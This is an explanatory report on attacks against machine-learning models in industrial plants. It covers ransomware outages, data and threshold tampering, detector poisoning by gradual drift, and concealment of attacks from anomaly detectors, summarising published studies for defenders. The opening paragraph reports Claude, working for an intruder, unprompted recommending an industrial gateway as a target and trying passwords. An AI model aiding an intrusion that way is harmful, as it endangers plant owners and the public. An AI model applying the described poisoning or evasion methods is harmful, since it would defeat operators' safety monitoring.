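Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion in which an attacker used Claude to explore an internal network. Claude found a management interface for industrial data, recognised it as a possible gateway to the plant and recommended it as a priority target, although the attacker hadn't asked about industrial equipment. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Many criminals who enter an office network wouldn't recognise a historian or a SCADA gateway, and AI tools may weaken the protection this has given plants by identifying such systems for them. An AI tool could presumably identify a server that holds trained models in the same way.

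Such tools had become common by the autumn. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post of 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks since September with software that security testers originally designed for authorised trials. Attackers combine it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. Martin (2026) summarises these findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

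The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. For the warehouse, that key could be the training program's historian password in an old settings file. The tools are noisy at present, which makes them easier to detect and may also make the rise look somewhat larger than it is. The agency's view had changed quickly, though. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise to match the number of flaws AI was uncovering.

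The FBI's warning of 5 December covers similar attacks around the world since at least October in "multiple critical infrastructure sectors", though it names only government and law enforcement. It describes tools that automate an intrusion from the first survey of a network to the theft of data, and that quickly exploit several minor configuration mistakes together to gain administrator access. The warning calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", a term that Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces to a Trump administration executive order. Skinner adds that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, some of them on critical infrastructure organisations. Neither agency reports that the attackers reached industrial controllers or plant models.

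*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December, describes a test in which AI models tried to break into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, at a median cost of $429. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

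The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal would have to get round the safeguards or use a weaker open model. The test also used an office network rather than an industrial one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's separate simulation of an industrial control system. A later version of the same model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

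At $168 a run, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. Real networks have defenders, and many attempts would fail, but at that price an attacker can afford a low success rate. Inexpensive automated attacks may matter most for small plants. When a skilled intruder had to spend weeks on each target, the owner of a cold-storage warehouse could reasonably expect the intruder to choose a bank instead, but an automated tool can try both.

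## Ransomware and the loss of a model or its data feed

An intruder who reaches the cold-storage warehouse's server will most likely want money, and a quick way to get it is to stop something the owner needs. A machine-learning component loses availability when the plant can't get timely output from it computed from current data. This may happen even though the trained model is unharmed. A demand model is useless if its server won't start, and nearly useless if its newest temperature reading is from yesterday.

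Stale data counts as a loss of availability, not integrity, as long as nobody has altered it. The readings were true when the historian stored them, and the plant has lost access to newer ones. A replay attack compromises integrity because the attacker passes off old readings as new.

### What the operator sees

Five kinds of failure can take a model away from the people who use it. The last column gives rough estimates for the warehouse.

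| What happens | What the operator sees | How soon staff notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware encrypts the model's server | An error or an empty panel where the forecast was | Minutes |
| A shared identity or cloud service fails | Forecasts stop, perhaps hours later, and staff may be unable to log in | Minutes to hours |
| Other programs take over the processors | Forecasts arrive late or not at all | Hours to days |
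| The server runs but its data stops or freezes | A normal-looking forecast that hardly changes | Hours, or only after something goes wrong |
| Training data and stored model versions disappear | Nothing | The next restart or retraining |

When ransomware encrypts a model's server, the failure is easy to notice if the model normally produces a number. It is harder to notice if the model is an anomaly detector, which normally raises no alarms. An operator who has seen no alarms for a week has no reason to suspect that the detector stopped days ago, unless the screen also shows whether it is running.

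An identity server failure can take time to affect the prediction service, which has to log in to the historian. If the server goes down at noon, an existing login may last until the evening. If the model runs in a supplier's data centre, ransomware there can stop the forecasts at a plant whose own network is uninfected.

Hijacked processors matter most to models with tight deadlines. If a miner took about 60% of the processing power, as in the second ShadowRay campaign, the demand model might cope with the remaining 40%, since it has 15 minutes for each forecast. But a model that inspects welds by camera, and needs 40 milliseconds per picture on a free machine, would need 100 milliseconds with 40% of the processing power. It would then fall behind a camera that takes 15 pictures a second.

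If stored files are lost, the prediction service can keep running at first because it has already loaded the model into memory. Problems start when the server restarts and can't find the model file, or when the training program finds no data. Ransomware groups often deliberately target stored copies. Dragos' *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q2 2026* describes an intrusion by the Akira group, which spent several days stealing logins and destroying backups before it encrypted anything. Another operation, WantToCry, remotely encrypts files on exposed Windows file shares without running any malware on the victim's machines. A plant that keeps its model versions in a shared folder could lose them this way without the antivirus software on the model's server detecting anything.

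The warehouse can train a new model if the historian is intact. Without the historian, a new demand model will need about a year of readings to cover every season. The fault model is harder to replace, because the few recorded breakdowns it was trained on may have taken a decade to collect.

### When the hypervisor goes

A hypervisor stores each virtual server as a few large files. Ransomware that runs on the hypervisor can encrypt those files and stop all the servers at once, regardless of the security software on each server. The Gentlemen, one of the three most active groups in the second quarter of 2026, has ransomware for Windows, Linux and ESXi, a widely used hypervisor from VMware. Dragos reports that in at least one Akira case, the attackers created a new virtual server on the victim's hypervisor and launched the ransomware from there. The new server presumably had none of the company's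 security software.

In the warehouse, this would stop the historian and all three models. Many plants also run their supervisory system on a hypervisor, so their operators would suffer loss of view (they can no longer see the state of the process) and loss of control (they can no longer command it). Dragos points out that the physical equipment still works. If this happened in the warehouse, someone would have to check the room temperatures with a thermometer. A chemical plant would probably shut down.

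According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, Dragos found that disruption in 2025 often came through ESXi machines and through support servers that ran historian and engineering functions. These machines are also natural places to run a predictive model.

Companies often record such attacks as IT incidents because the servers run Windows, even when the software on them supervises a plant. Dragos therefore thinks that ransomware affects far more industrial operations than the counts suggest. Dragos benefits if companies agree, but the mistake is easy to make. It would be even easier when an attack disables a model, because an incident report that lists 14 encrypted virtual servers is unlikely to mention that one of them ran a model that forecast demand.

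### A forecast stuck at 400 kW

A model that stops may do less harm than one that keeps running on frozen data. Suppose the warehouse's owner has connected the demand model directly to the compressor controllers, so that the compressors supply as much cooling as the model forecasts. At noon, ransomware encrypts the server that passes readings to the historian but leaves the model's server unharmed. Every 15 minutes, the prediction service retrieves the latest readings, which are still those from noon, and forecasts the same demand, 400 kW.

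In the afternoon, warm weather and a run of deliveries raise the real demand to 700 kW. The compressors remove 400 kW of heat, which leaves 300 kW to warm the store. It takes 1,500 kWh to warm the store by one degree, so the temperature rises by

(700 − 400) / 1,500 = 0.2 °C per hour.

At that rate, the store takes ten hours to warm from −20 °C to −18 °C, a common upper limit for frozen food. The calculation assumes the whole store is at one temperature, but the air near the doors warms much faster than the middle of a pallet, so some of the food would be at risk sooner. The thermometers would also show the problem sooner, as long as the operator's screen still received live readings.

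Suppose the prediction service crashes instead. A well-designed controller will detect that forecasts have stopped arriving. If it hands over to a local thermostat after two missed forecasts, the store is short of cooling for half an hour and warms by at most 0.1 degrees. Frozen data doesn't trigger this handover because forecasts still arrive on schedule with new timestamps. To detect frozen data, the controller would have to check the age of the readings used to make each forecast as well as the age of the forecast itself.

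A thermostat that can override the model limits the damage in both cases. If it takes over at −19 °C, the store can warm by only one degree under the frozen forecast, which takes five hours. Without a thermostat, if the controllers hold their last setting, a crashed model also leaves the compressors at 400 kW, and the store warms just as fast. The crash is then better only because the operator can see that the forecast is missing.

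The warehouse described earlier is safer than this version because an operator approves the demand model's proposals and the room controllers respond to their own thermometers. A frozen forecast there would mostly cost money. A forecast that froze too high would waste electricity in either version.

If the data freezes at noon while a compressor is healthy, the fault model will keep reporting the compressor as healthy even if a bearing fails at three. The anomaly detector may detect the freeze, because real readings normally fluctuate a little, but only if it tracks how readings vary over time rather than evaluating each one separately.

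### Encryption, precautionary shutdown and theft

News reports use "ransomware attack" for three events that affect a model very differently. In the simplest case, the attackers encrypt the servers and the model stops because its files are unreadable.

In a precautionary shutdown, the owner turns off or disconnects systems to keep the malware from spreading. A model can then be out of service for days even though no attacker touched it. Its files are intact, so recovery mostly means checking and reconnecting the servers. The shutdown can still do physical harm if it includes the machinery. If the warehouse's owner stopped the compressors while demand was 700 kW, the store would warm by almost half a degree an hour and reach −18 °C in a little over four hours.

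In theft-only extortion, attackers copy data and threaten to publish it, but they don't encrypt anything. The models keep running, but the owner loses confidentiality. Dragos reports that extortion continued to shift towards theft alone in the second quarter of 2026. Stormous, a group that mixes political slogans with extortion, went from one claimed industrial victim in the first quarter to 15 in the second.

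One attack can combine all three, and early accounts may mistake one for another. In May 2026, researchers reassessed an apparently routine case of extortion under the Chaos ransomware brand and concluded that it was probably the work of MuddyWater, a group that the US government links to Iran's intelligence ministry. The intruders had encrypted nothing and had put more effort into keeping their access than a criminal gang would need to.

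### How many attacks there are

Ransomware groups hit about 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, according to Dragos, which tracked 119 such groups that year and 80 the year before. Its quarterly counts since the middle of 2025 are:

| Quarter | Industrial incidents worldwide | Share in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 742 | 72% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,211 | 68% |
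| January to March 2026 | 1,020 | 62% |
| April to June 2026 | 1,140 | 65% |
| July to September 2026 | About 1,265 | 69% |

The last total is an estimate. Mooney (2026), in *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026*, reports an 11% rise in Dragos's count, and FoodProcessing's *Manufacturing accounts for 69% of industrial ransomware incidents* gives 876 incidents in manufacturing. Both figures imply a total of about 1,265, around 70% more than a year earlier. Manufacturing's share climbed steadily through 2026, as FoodProcessing also reports, but only back to about its late-2025 level.

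Dragos compiles these counts from victims' public statements and from leak sites, where gangs name companies to press them for payment. This method can miss companies that pay quickly and don't disclose the attack. Nobuo Miwa, head of the Tokyo security firm S&J, says that only "a tiny fraction" of attacks become public, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cyberattacks hit global companies from factory floors to IPO* (2026). The method can also overcount, since gangs may exaggerate. Dragos warns that a leak-site post with a few stolen files can make an attack look damaging whether or not it disrupted anything.

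The counts therefore don't measure how many plants stopped. They include theft-only cases, and "industrial" is a broad category. Of the 747 manufacturing incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 176 were in construction. The total also includes 64 government bodies, but only eight electric utilities and four water utilities. By contrast, every OT ransomware case that Dragos responded to in 2025 involved significant disruption. That sample overrepresents disruptive cases, because a company is more likely to call in OT specialists when production has stopped.

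Nobody publishes a count of victims that lost a machine-learning component. If the 747 manufacturers used AI in production at the roughly 4.5% rate extrapolated earlier for the EU, about 34 of them would have had a model to lose. The real number could easily be double or half that, since the victims are spread around the world and larger firms use more AI.

Dragos also measures how far ransomware groups get against the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, a standard two-stage model of industrial attacks. In Stage 1, intruders enter the network and learn about it. In Stage 2, they develop, test and carry out an attack on the control system itself. Dragos observed no ransomware operator reaching Stage 2 in the second quarter of 2026, and found no confirmed case in the last quarter of 2025.

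Some cases may have gone unseen, since fewer than 10% of OT networks have monitoring, according to a Dragos estimate reported by Help Net Security. The finding is still plausible, because criminals have little reason to learn how a compressor controller works when encrypting ordinary servers already stops production. It should be less reassuring about models than about controllers, because in late 2025 the groups concentrated on identity services, file servers, virtualisation and production-management systems, and a plant's models typically depend on several of these.

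### Six stoppages

The six incidents below show how long the systems around a model can be out of action. None of the published accounts mentions a machine-learning component failing. That is only weak evidence that none failed, because companies tell investors and customers which factories have stopped but rarely list the affected software.

The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro found ransomware called LockerGoga on its network in the early hours of 19 March 2019 and disconnected its plants to contain it. Its smelters kept running with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shaped parts was disrupted most, and several of its plants stopped. A week later that division was back to 70–80% of normal output, though its building-products unit was still almost at a standstill. Hydro didn't pay the ransom and estimated the cost for the first half of the year at up to 650 million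 kroner, or about $75 million. The smelters probably coped better because they do the same thing day and night, while staff at a plant that makes parts to order need to know what each customer wants. Similarly, a plant with steady demand may be able to do without a model's forecast for much longer than one whose demand changes every day.

Blue Yonder comes closest of the six to a documented loss of machine learning. The company sells supply-chain software, including machine-learning demand forecasts, and hosts much of it for customers. On 21 November 2024, ransomware disrupted that hosted service. The British supermarket chain Morrisons lost its warehouse system for fresh food and switched to a backup process. Starbucks managers in North America had to calculate employees' hours by hand. About two weeks later, Blue Yonder had restored service to some customers and was still working on others.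 Some customers may well have lost their forecasts too, but the failures customers described publicly were in warehouse management and staff scheduling. The attack shows that one supplier's outage can disrupt many companies whose own networks are unharmed.

West Pharmaceutical Services, which makes packaging and delivery systems for injectable drugs, disclosed an attack on 4 May 2026. The attackers had copied data and then encrypted files, and West shut down its systems worldwide as a precaution. Dragos reports that this disrupted shipping, receiving and manufacturing at sites in several countries, although the attackers had not compromised a control system. By 14 May the company had restored its core business systems and was restarting critical production at some sites, with no date for a full recovery. The stoppage therefore lasted at least ten days at some sites. It is unclear how much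 of it was due to the encryption and how much to the shutdown.

Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, lost the whole network at its complex in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, on 1 May. Production systems went offline and staff recorded their working hours on paper. The company confirmed on 12 May that the attack had affected its plants in Wisconsin and Texas, and Dragos estimates that the disruption lasted about two weeks. A group called Nitrogen claimed to have taken about 8 terabytes of files. An electronics factory like this probably uses machine-learning models to inspect products by camera, and a network outage would block any images or results that those models had to receive or send over the network. There is no record of whether this happened at Mount Pleasant.

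Mackay Sugar, Australia's second-largest producer of raw sugar, disclosed an attack on 10 June, a few days into its crushing season. The company stopped milling and cane haulage at two of its three mills; the third had not yet started its season. Two days later, one mill resumed limited crushing under manual control to process cane that farmers had already cut, which loses sugar as it waits. The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, claimed the attack on 15 June. Dragos believes, with low confidence, that the attack mainly affected office IT, and has no evidence that the attackers reached the control systems. The manual restart suggests that at least some of the machinery still worked and that the mill lacked the systems that normally coordinate it.

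LG Energy Solution, a South Korean maker of batteries for electric cars, detected an attack early on Sunday 6 December 2026 and shut down its networks at home and abroad. Production stopped worldwide. *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that by Monday seven of its 15 plants had passed security checks and restarted, all seven in the United States. South Korean media say the company suspects ransomware, but it has not confirmed this publicly. The company told the news agency Yonhap that the malware had never been activated.

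If that is right, the precaution alone caused the stoppage. Any model that relied on those networks would have lost its data or its users for a day or more, even if no files were encrypted. The company may still have chosen well, because it could not know on Sunday how far the attack would spread. An earlier attack, in November 2025, had disrupted only one of its overseas plants. LG CNS, the group's IT services company, found suspicious activity the same weekend in the virtual desktops it runs for several LG companies. Antoniuk reports that it is unclear whether that activity is connected to the attack.

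## Tampering with the data and files a model depends on

An intruder who can encrypt the cold-storage warehouse's files can usually edit them too. Most criminals have little reason to, since a slightly wrong forecast gives them nothing to hold for ransom. A saboteur might edit the files because the models keep running after the change and the operators keep relying on them.

### What an intruder could change

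| Target | Crude change | Calculated change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live readings | Freeze a sensor at one value | Compute false values that keep a detector's error low | At the next prediction |
| Stored history | Delete or scramble a month of readings | Shift readings a little each week so that the model learns a false normal | At the next retraining |
| Labels | Change them at random | Mark the few recorded breakdowns as healthy | At the next retraining |
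| Preprocessing settings | Swap two sensors | Rescale one sensor just enough to hide a planned fault | When the prediction service reloads its settings |
| Alarm threshold | Set it so high that no alarm ever sounds | Set it just above the error that a planned attack will cause | When the service reloads its settings |
| Model file | Replace it with an old version | Train in a backdoor | When the service reloads the model |

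An intruder can make a crude change without knowing what the model has learned, but must know at least roughly how the model will respond to make a calculated one.

Crude changes to data often show up quickly. If someone scrambles a month of pressure readings, a model retrained on them will probably forecast badly on the weeks that engineers held back for testing. A carefully designed change can escape detection in that test, particularly if the intruder alters the held-back weeks in the same way.

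Crude changes to settings are harder to notice. A small program rescales each vibration reading before it reaches the fault model, so that 0 to 10 millimetres per second becomes 0 to 1. If an intruder changes the 10 in the settings file to 20, every input halves. The model then gets the same input from a failing compressor vibrating at 8 millimetres per second as it used to get from a healthy one at 4, although the stored readings, the labels and the model's parameters are all still correct. Retraining can undo this attack if the training program uses the same settings file, because the next model is trained on the halved scale and detects the failing compressor again.

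The alarm threshold is often a single number, which an intruder can change without using any mathematics. Raising it silences the detector, and lowering it produces so many false alarms that staff may switch the detector off.

An intruder who can write to the model's server therefore rarely needs to calculate an attack. Calculation matters more to someone who controls only a few sensors or one network link and has to get past a detector they can't edit. The attacks in the experiments below all work through readings or the messages that carry them. None of the experiments tests edits to thresholds, scaling or model files, perhaps because the outcome would be predictable.

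### How an anomaly detector raises an alarm

An anomaly detector predicts what a sensor should read, compares the prediction with the actual reading and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. Let y be the reading, ŷ the prediction and τ the threshold. The error is

r = |y − ŷ|,

and the detector raises an alarm when r > τ. Suppose the warehouse's detector predicts a refrigerant pressure of 10.0 bar and has a threshold of 0.5 bar. A reading of 10.3 raises no alarm, but a reading of 10.7 does.

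Some detectors forecast the next reading from earlier ones. Others use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of readings from many sensors into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. The reconstruction serves as the prediction. Engineers train the autoencoder only on normal operation, so it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly.

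With many sensors, the detector has to combine their errors. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied a detector that averages the squared errors of all n sensors:

ε = (1/n) × [(y₁ − ŷ₁)² + … + (yₙ − ŷₙ)²].

The detector sets its threshold above 99.5% of the errors in the training data. About one normal moment in 200 would still exceed it, so the detector also averages the error over several time steps before raising an alarm.

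The detector in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) instead takes the largest error among the sensors at each moment and raises an alarm only if that error stays above the threshold throughout a time window.

Averaging the errors across sensors dilutes a fault in any one of them. If one sensor out of 82 is wrong by 1 unit and the rest are perfect, the average squared error is only about 0.012. The largest-error rule avoids this, but one moment of ordinary readings is enough to cancel an alarm that was building up.

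Researchers often measure a detector by its recall, the share of attack records it flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms, so a plant can't lower it indefinitely.

### How retraining can shift what counts as normal

When engineers retrain a detector to keep up with drifting equipment, they usually leave out any data that raised an alarm. An intruder who can falsify readings can exploit this by keeping each false reading just inside the alarm threshold.

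Suppose the real refrigerant pressure is steady at 10.0 bar and the threshold is 0.5 bar. Each week, the intruder changes the pressure readings sent to the historian and the detector to 0.4 bar above the current prediction. Each weekly retraining then moves the prediction halfway towards those readings, raising it by 0.2 bar.

| Week | Prediction | False reading | Error | Prediction after retraining | Error against the original model |
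|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 0.4 | 10.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 0.4 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

The detector's error never goes above 0.4, so it never raises an alarm. After five weeks, its prediction has drifted by

5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 bar.

If the real pressure now rises to 11.0 bar, the intruder can stop falsifying the readings, because the detector treats 11.0 as normal. Five weeks earlier, the same reading would have differed from the expected value by twice the threshold. The warehouse's separate safety trip would still work.

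Five weeks is realistic because ransomware groups wait longer than that on average before they attack. A lower threshold would slow the intruder down. At 0.25, with false readings 0.2 above the prediction, the same drift would take ten weeks.

The attack shifts the detector's accepted range without widening it. By the end, even a true reading of 10.0 bar would raise an alarm, so the intruder has to keep falsifying the readings until the real pressure rises.

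The last column of the table shows how a fixed reference copy of the model would reveal the drift. If the engineers keep the week-one model without retraining it and run it on the same readings, its error reaches 0.6 in the second week and exceeds the threshold. Its prediction stays at 10.0, so the error grows as the false readings drift, whereas a retrained model's predictions move with the readings and let the intruder keep the error small.

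A reference copy also reacts to normal changes, such as wear or a hot summer. Kravchik and colleagues cite research on two sets of recordings made at different times in one test plant. Normal drift between them had made the older detector useless. Engineers could allow for drift by widening the reference copy's threshold. At 0.9, it would still raise an alarm in week four. Someone would then have to check the pressure with a separate gauge, because the alarm can't distinguish an attack from a worn compressor. The copy also has to predate the tampering, since one made at the start of week four would already be wrong by 0.6 bar.

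### Two poisoning studies with opposite results

A real detector is harder to poison than this example suggests, because it tracks several related sensors. The false readings must make the detector accept the planned attack without raising an alarm themselves or stopping the detector from recognising normal operation.

Two studies from 2020 tested whether this is possible and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings cover 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. In a typical attack, a false reading makes a tank look nearly empty, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows.

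Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found the detectors hard to poison. They tried to make an autoencoder accept ten of the recorded attacks by gradually retraining it, but it accepted none of them at full size. In one attack, the false water level reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest value in the training data was 1.0.

Scaled-down versions of four attacks did get through. For three of these, adding two related sensors to the model stopped the poisoning. The fourth needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1, they could not find a way to poison the detector for that attack either.

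The second study, by Kravchik and colleagues, appeared in December 2020 and tested seven of the same ten attacks. Six succeeded at every sequence length tested (the number of consecutive readings the detector processes together). The exception was an attack that lowers the reported water level by a millimetre every second. It succeeded easily with a threshold of 0.2, but only at the shortest sequence length when the threshold was 0.1.

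The later paper doesn't cite the earlier one, so the explanation has to come from comparing the designs. Additional sensors can't account for the difference, because two of the attacks failed in the first study and succeeded in the second with the same four sensors in the model.

The most likely cause is that the false readings in the two studies differed in how far they were from normal values. The first study used the recorded attack values, most of which were far outside anything in the training data. The second study simulated the attacks by making the same kinds of change to data from normal days, because its researchers didn't have the true readings from the attack days. This probably kept the false values closer to the normal range. Tests on artificial signals in both papers support this explanation, since false readings within the signal's usual range were easier to get accepted than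 readings beyond it. However, the two studies also retrained their detectors differently, and nobody seems to have tested the possible causes separately.

If this explanation is right, the second result matters more to a plant, because an attacker can make a tank overflow by reporting an ordinary low level, rather than an impossible one, while the tank is full.

The second study also found that lower thresholds and longer sequences made poisoning harder. For the water-plant data, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. On artificial signals, running two detectors with different sequence lengths was even more effective. For one attack, poisoning one detector alone took eight stretches of false data and poisoning the other alone took five, but poisoning both together took 62. Larger attacks on artificial signals often needed more false data than the whole original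 training set, which a human operator might notice. On the water-plant data, however, a single stretch of false data was sometimes enough.

Both studies assume an attacker with little access but detailed knowledge. The attacker controls a sensor or its cable, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value. The attacker could do this at a remote pumping station without entering the plant's network. The attacker also knows the detector's parameters and, at least in the main scenario, when it retrains. Kravchik and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that states often carry out attacks on industrial systems. In practice, the attacker would probably need to get the model file from an insider or supplier, or copy it from its server through an ordinary intrusion. Read access to the server would be enough, and the copying might leave few traces.

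### Hiding an attack by changing a few sensors

An attacker who can't wait for retraining can try to deceive the existing detector. Erba and colleagues tested this with data from 82 sensors at WADI, a water-distribution test plant at the same university in Singapore. In their experiments, the attacker hides a physical attack already under way by changing the sensor readings on their way to the detector. Without concealment, the detector's recall was 0.68.

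The table gives recall after three kinds of concealment. The last column assumes an attacker who controls only the sensors connected to one controller.

| Method | All sensors | One controller's sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old normal readings | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Calculation by an attacker who knows the detector | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Calculation by an attacker who doesn't | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Replay works very well if the attacker can replace all the data, but badly if they can replace only part of it, because the old readings no longer fit the current ones. If someone replayed yesterday's refrigerant pressure in the warehouse but left today's motor current alone, the two readings would not match. In a second set of tests, on a simulated water network with 43 sensors, partial replay raised more alarms than no concealment unless the attacker controlled about 40 of the sensors.

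An attacker can overcome most of this limitation by calculating which readings to change and how. One who knew how the WADI detector worked cut its recall to 0.12 by changing the readings of only four of the 82 sensors. The attacker finds the sensor that contributes most to the error, changes its reading to a more plausible value within the normal range, and repeats this until the total error falls below the detector's threshold.

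An attacker who doesn't know the detector can eavesdrop on normal traffic and use it to train a separate neural network that makes abnormal readings look normal. When the attacker could change every sensor's readings, training on sixteen hours of traffic reduced the detector's recall to 0.24. Training on the full data should have helped the attacker more, but it reduced recall only to 0.31, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

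Erba and colleagues also ran their methods live on the WADI plant. They staged five physical disturbances, and the detector caught four when they were not concealed but none when they were. The network-based method took about 5 milliseconds per set of readings, which was fast enough because new readings arrived only every ten seconds. The researchers simulated the change to the readings instead of breaking into the plant's network, so the test does not show how hard the intrusion would be.

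*No Need to Know Physics* (2020) extended this work to four other detectors, using attacks that required no understanding of the physical process. One detector withstood invented sensor values unless the attacker could replay every reading. The study concludes that a detector has to check both how each sensor changes over time and how the sensors relate to one another. Without both checks, some detectors could miss even a sensor frozen at a constant value.

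This research assumes a deeper intrusion than the poisoning studies do. The attacker must be on the network between the controllers and the supervisory system, and must also cause the physical disturbance that needs hiding. Erba and colleagues mention that a software flaw in the historian or the detector's own machine could provide the same opportunity, but they didn't test this. That route is more likely in the warehouse, where the historian and the detector run on one physical machine. An intruder who controlled that machine could replace every reading the detector received, so plain replay would be enough to hide the disturbance.

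### What newer experiments change

The 2019 and 2020 experiments used fairly small neural networks and, apart from Erba's short live test, relied on recordings or simulations. Later research has tested attacks on other equipment, tried new defences and reduced some of the practical obstacles to poisoning.

Erba and colleagues considered adversarial training inapplicable because their kind of detector learns only from normal operation and the plant has no attack examples to add. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, generated such examples by altering records from the SWaT attack days. They combined the resulting 112,480 artificial attack records with 410,400 normal ones and trained three classifiers to tell the two apart.

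The study reports 95% accuracy, but only 12% of its test records were attacks, so a program that labelled every record normal would have scored 88%. One of the three classifiers, a random forest, labelled every record normal and missed all 53,900 attack records. The best classifier caught 34,060 of them, or 63%, with no false alarms. The third, a decision tree, caught 31,973 in its best run but only 46 in its worst.

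Even the 63% is probably too favourable. The researchers didn't train on the original attack records, but they made their artificial examples from the same recordings they later used for testing. A plant facing a new kind of attack wouldn't have that advantage. The study also measures a defence against false readings, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could poison a detector. The attacker it describes knows how the plant works and can intercept messages between sensors and controllers, which again assumes access to the plant's network or equipment.

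In *Baiting AI* (January 2026), Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues tested an attack that delays messages between a controller and the valves and level sensors of a liquid-mixing plant. Late commands make the valves work harder and the mixture less accurate. The attack does this without changing the training data or the content of any message.

Two programs control the delays. One decides when to interfere and for how long, and the other chooses which messages to hold back. Both learn by trial and error, earning rewards for disruption and losing them when a detector would flag the interference. The researchers trained the programs in a simulation, then tested them on physical equipment that included a Siemens controller and five neural-network detectors.

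| Attack | Recall across the five detectors |
|---|---|
| Random delays | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Learned delays, no knowledge of the detector | About 0.70 |
| Learned delays, partial knowledge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Learned delays, full knowledge | 0.001 or less |

The three rows for learned delays show the cautious version of the attack, which the researchers call "low and slow". It made the process miss its setpoints by about 3%. A more aggressive version caused errors of about 9% but was easier to detect when the attacker had partial knowledge.

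The 0.70 figure makes the detectors look better than they were. Only about half of their alarms in that test were correct, compared with at least 82% against random delays. Operators may soon stop investigating alarms if half of them are false. The attack was therefore fairly effective even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

Adversarial training helped somewhat. Recall rose to between 0.43 and 0.50 against an attacker with partial knowledge, but stayed below 0.1 against one with full knowledge. The strongest combination of defences that Pasikhani and colleagues tried, which included several detectors used together, reached an average of 0.52.

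This experiment assumes deeper access to the plant than any of the others. The attacker has to take over the controller, its input and output modules or the link between them, all at the bottom of the Purdue model. Someone who had only reached the warehouse's model server couldn't do this. The researchers expect the method to suit mixing and dosing, where small delays can go unnoticed, better than fast-moving machinery or safety systems, where a delay of a few milliseconds may be noticeable.

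Poisoning has also become more practical. The algorithms from 2020 were too slow for live use because each round of calculation on artificial signals took roughly 30 to 90 seconds. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes a transformation that the attacker computes in advance and applies to each new reading as it arrives. The anomaly score stays the same, so lowering the alarm threshold would not help detect the attack. The attack alters the data engineers use to design a controller, and the resulting controller can make the process seriously unstable.

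This attacker controls the link from the sensors while the plant is collecting data and also knows the true mathematical model of the process. Knowing the model is a lot to assume, because engineers design controllers from data mainly when they don't have one. An intruder might be able to estimate a model from stolen historian records, but the attack may then no longer be guaranteed to leave the score unchanged.

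Researchers still know less about poisoned training data than about evasion. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026) notes that poisoning studies have mostly concerned detectors that retrain during operation, including a later, more practical evaluation that built on Kravchik's work. They provide less evidence about contamination of the data used to develop a detector in the first place. This gap matters for a plant that is only now adding machine learning to an old historian. If an intruder altered the stored readings before the plant's engineers trained their first detector, the engineers would have no clean copy to compare later versions with.

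## From the model's server to control of the machinery

A false reading or an altered threshold harms a plant only when a person or program acts on the result. An intruder who has reached the model's server may prefer to control the machinery directly.

An attacker seizes control by giving commands that the equipment obeys. This differs from loss of view and loss of control, in which operators can no longer see or command the process. It also differs from a false display, in which the screens look plausible but are wrong, so operators see no reason to give commands, as happened when Stuxnet replayed normal readings.

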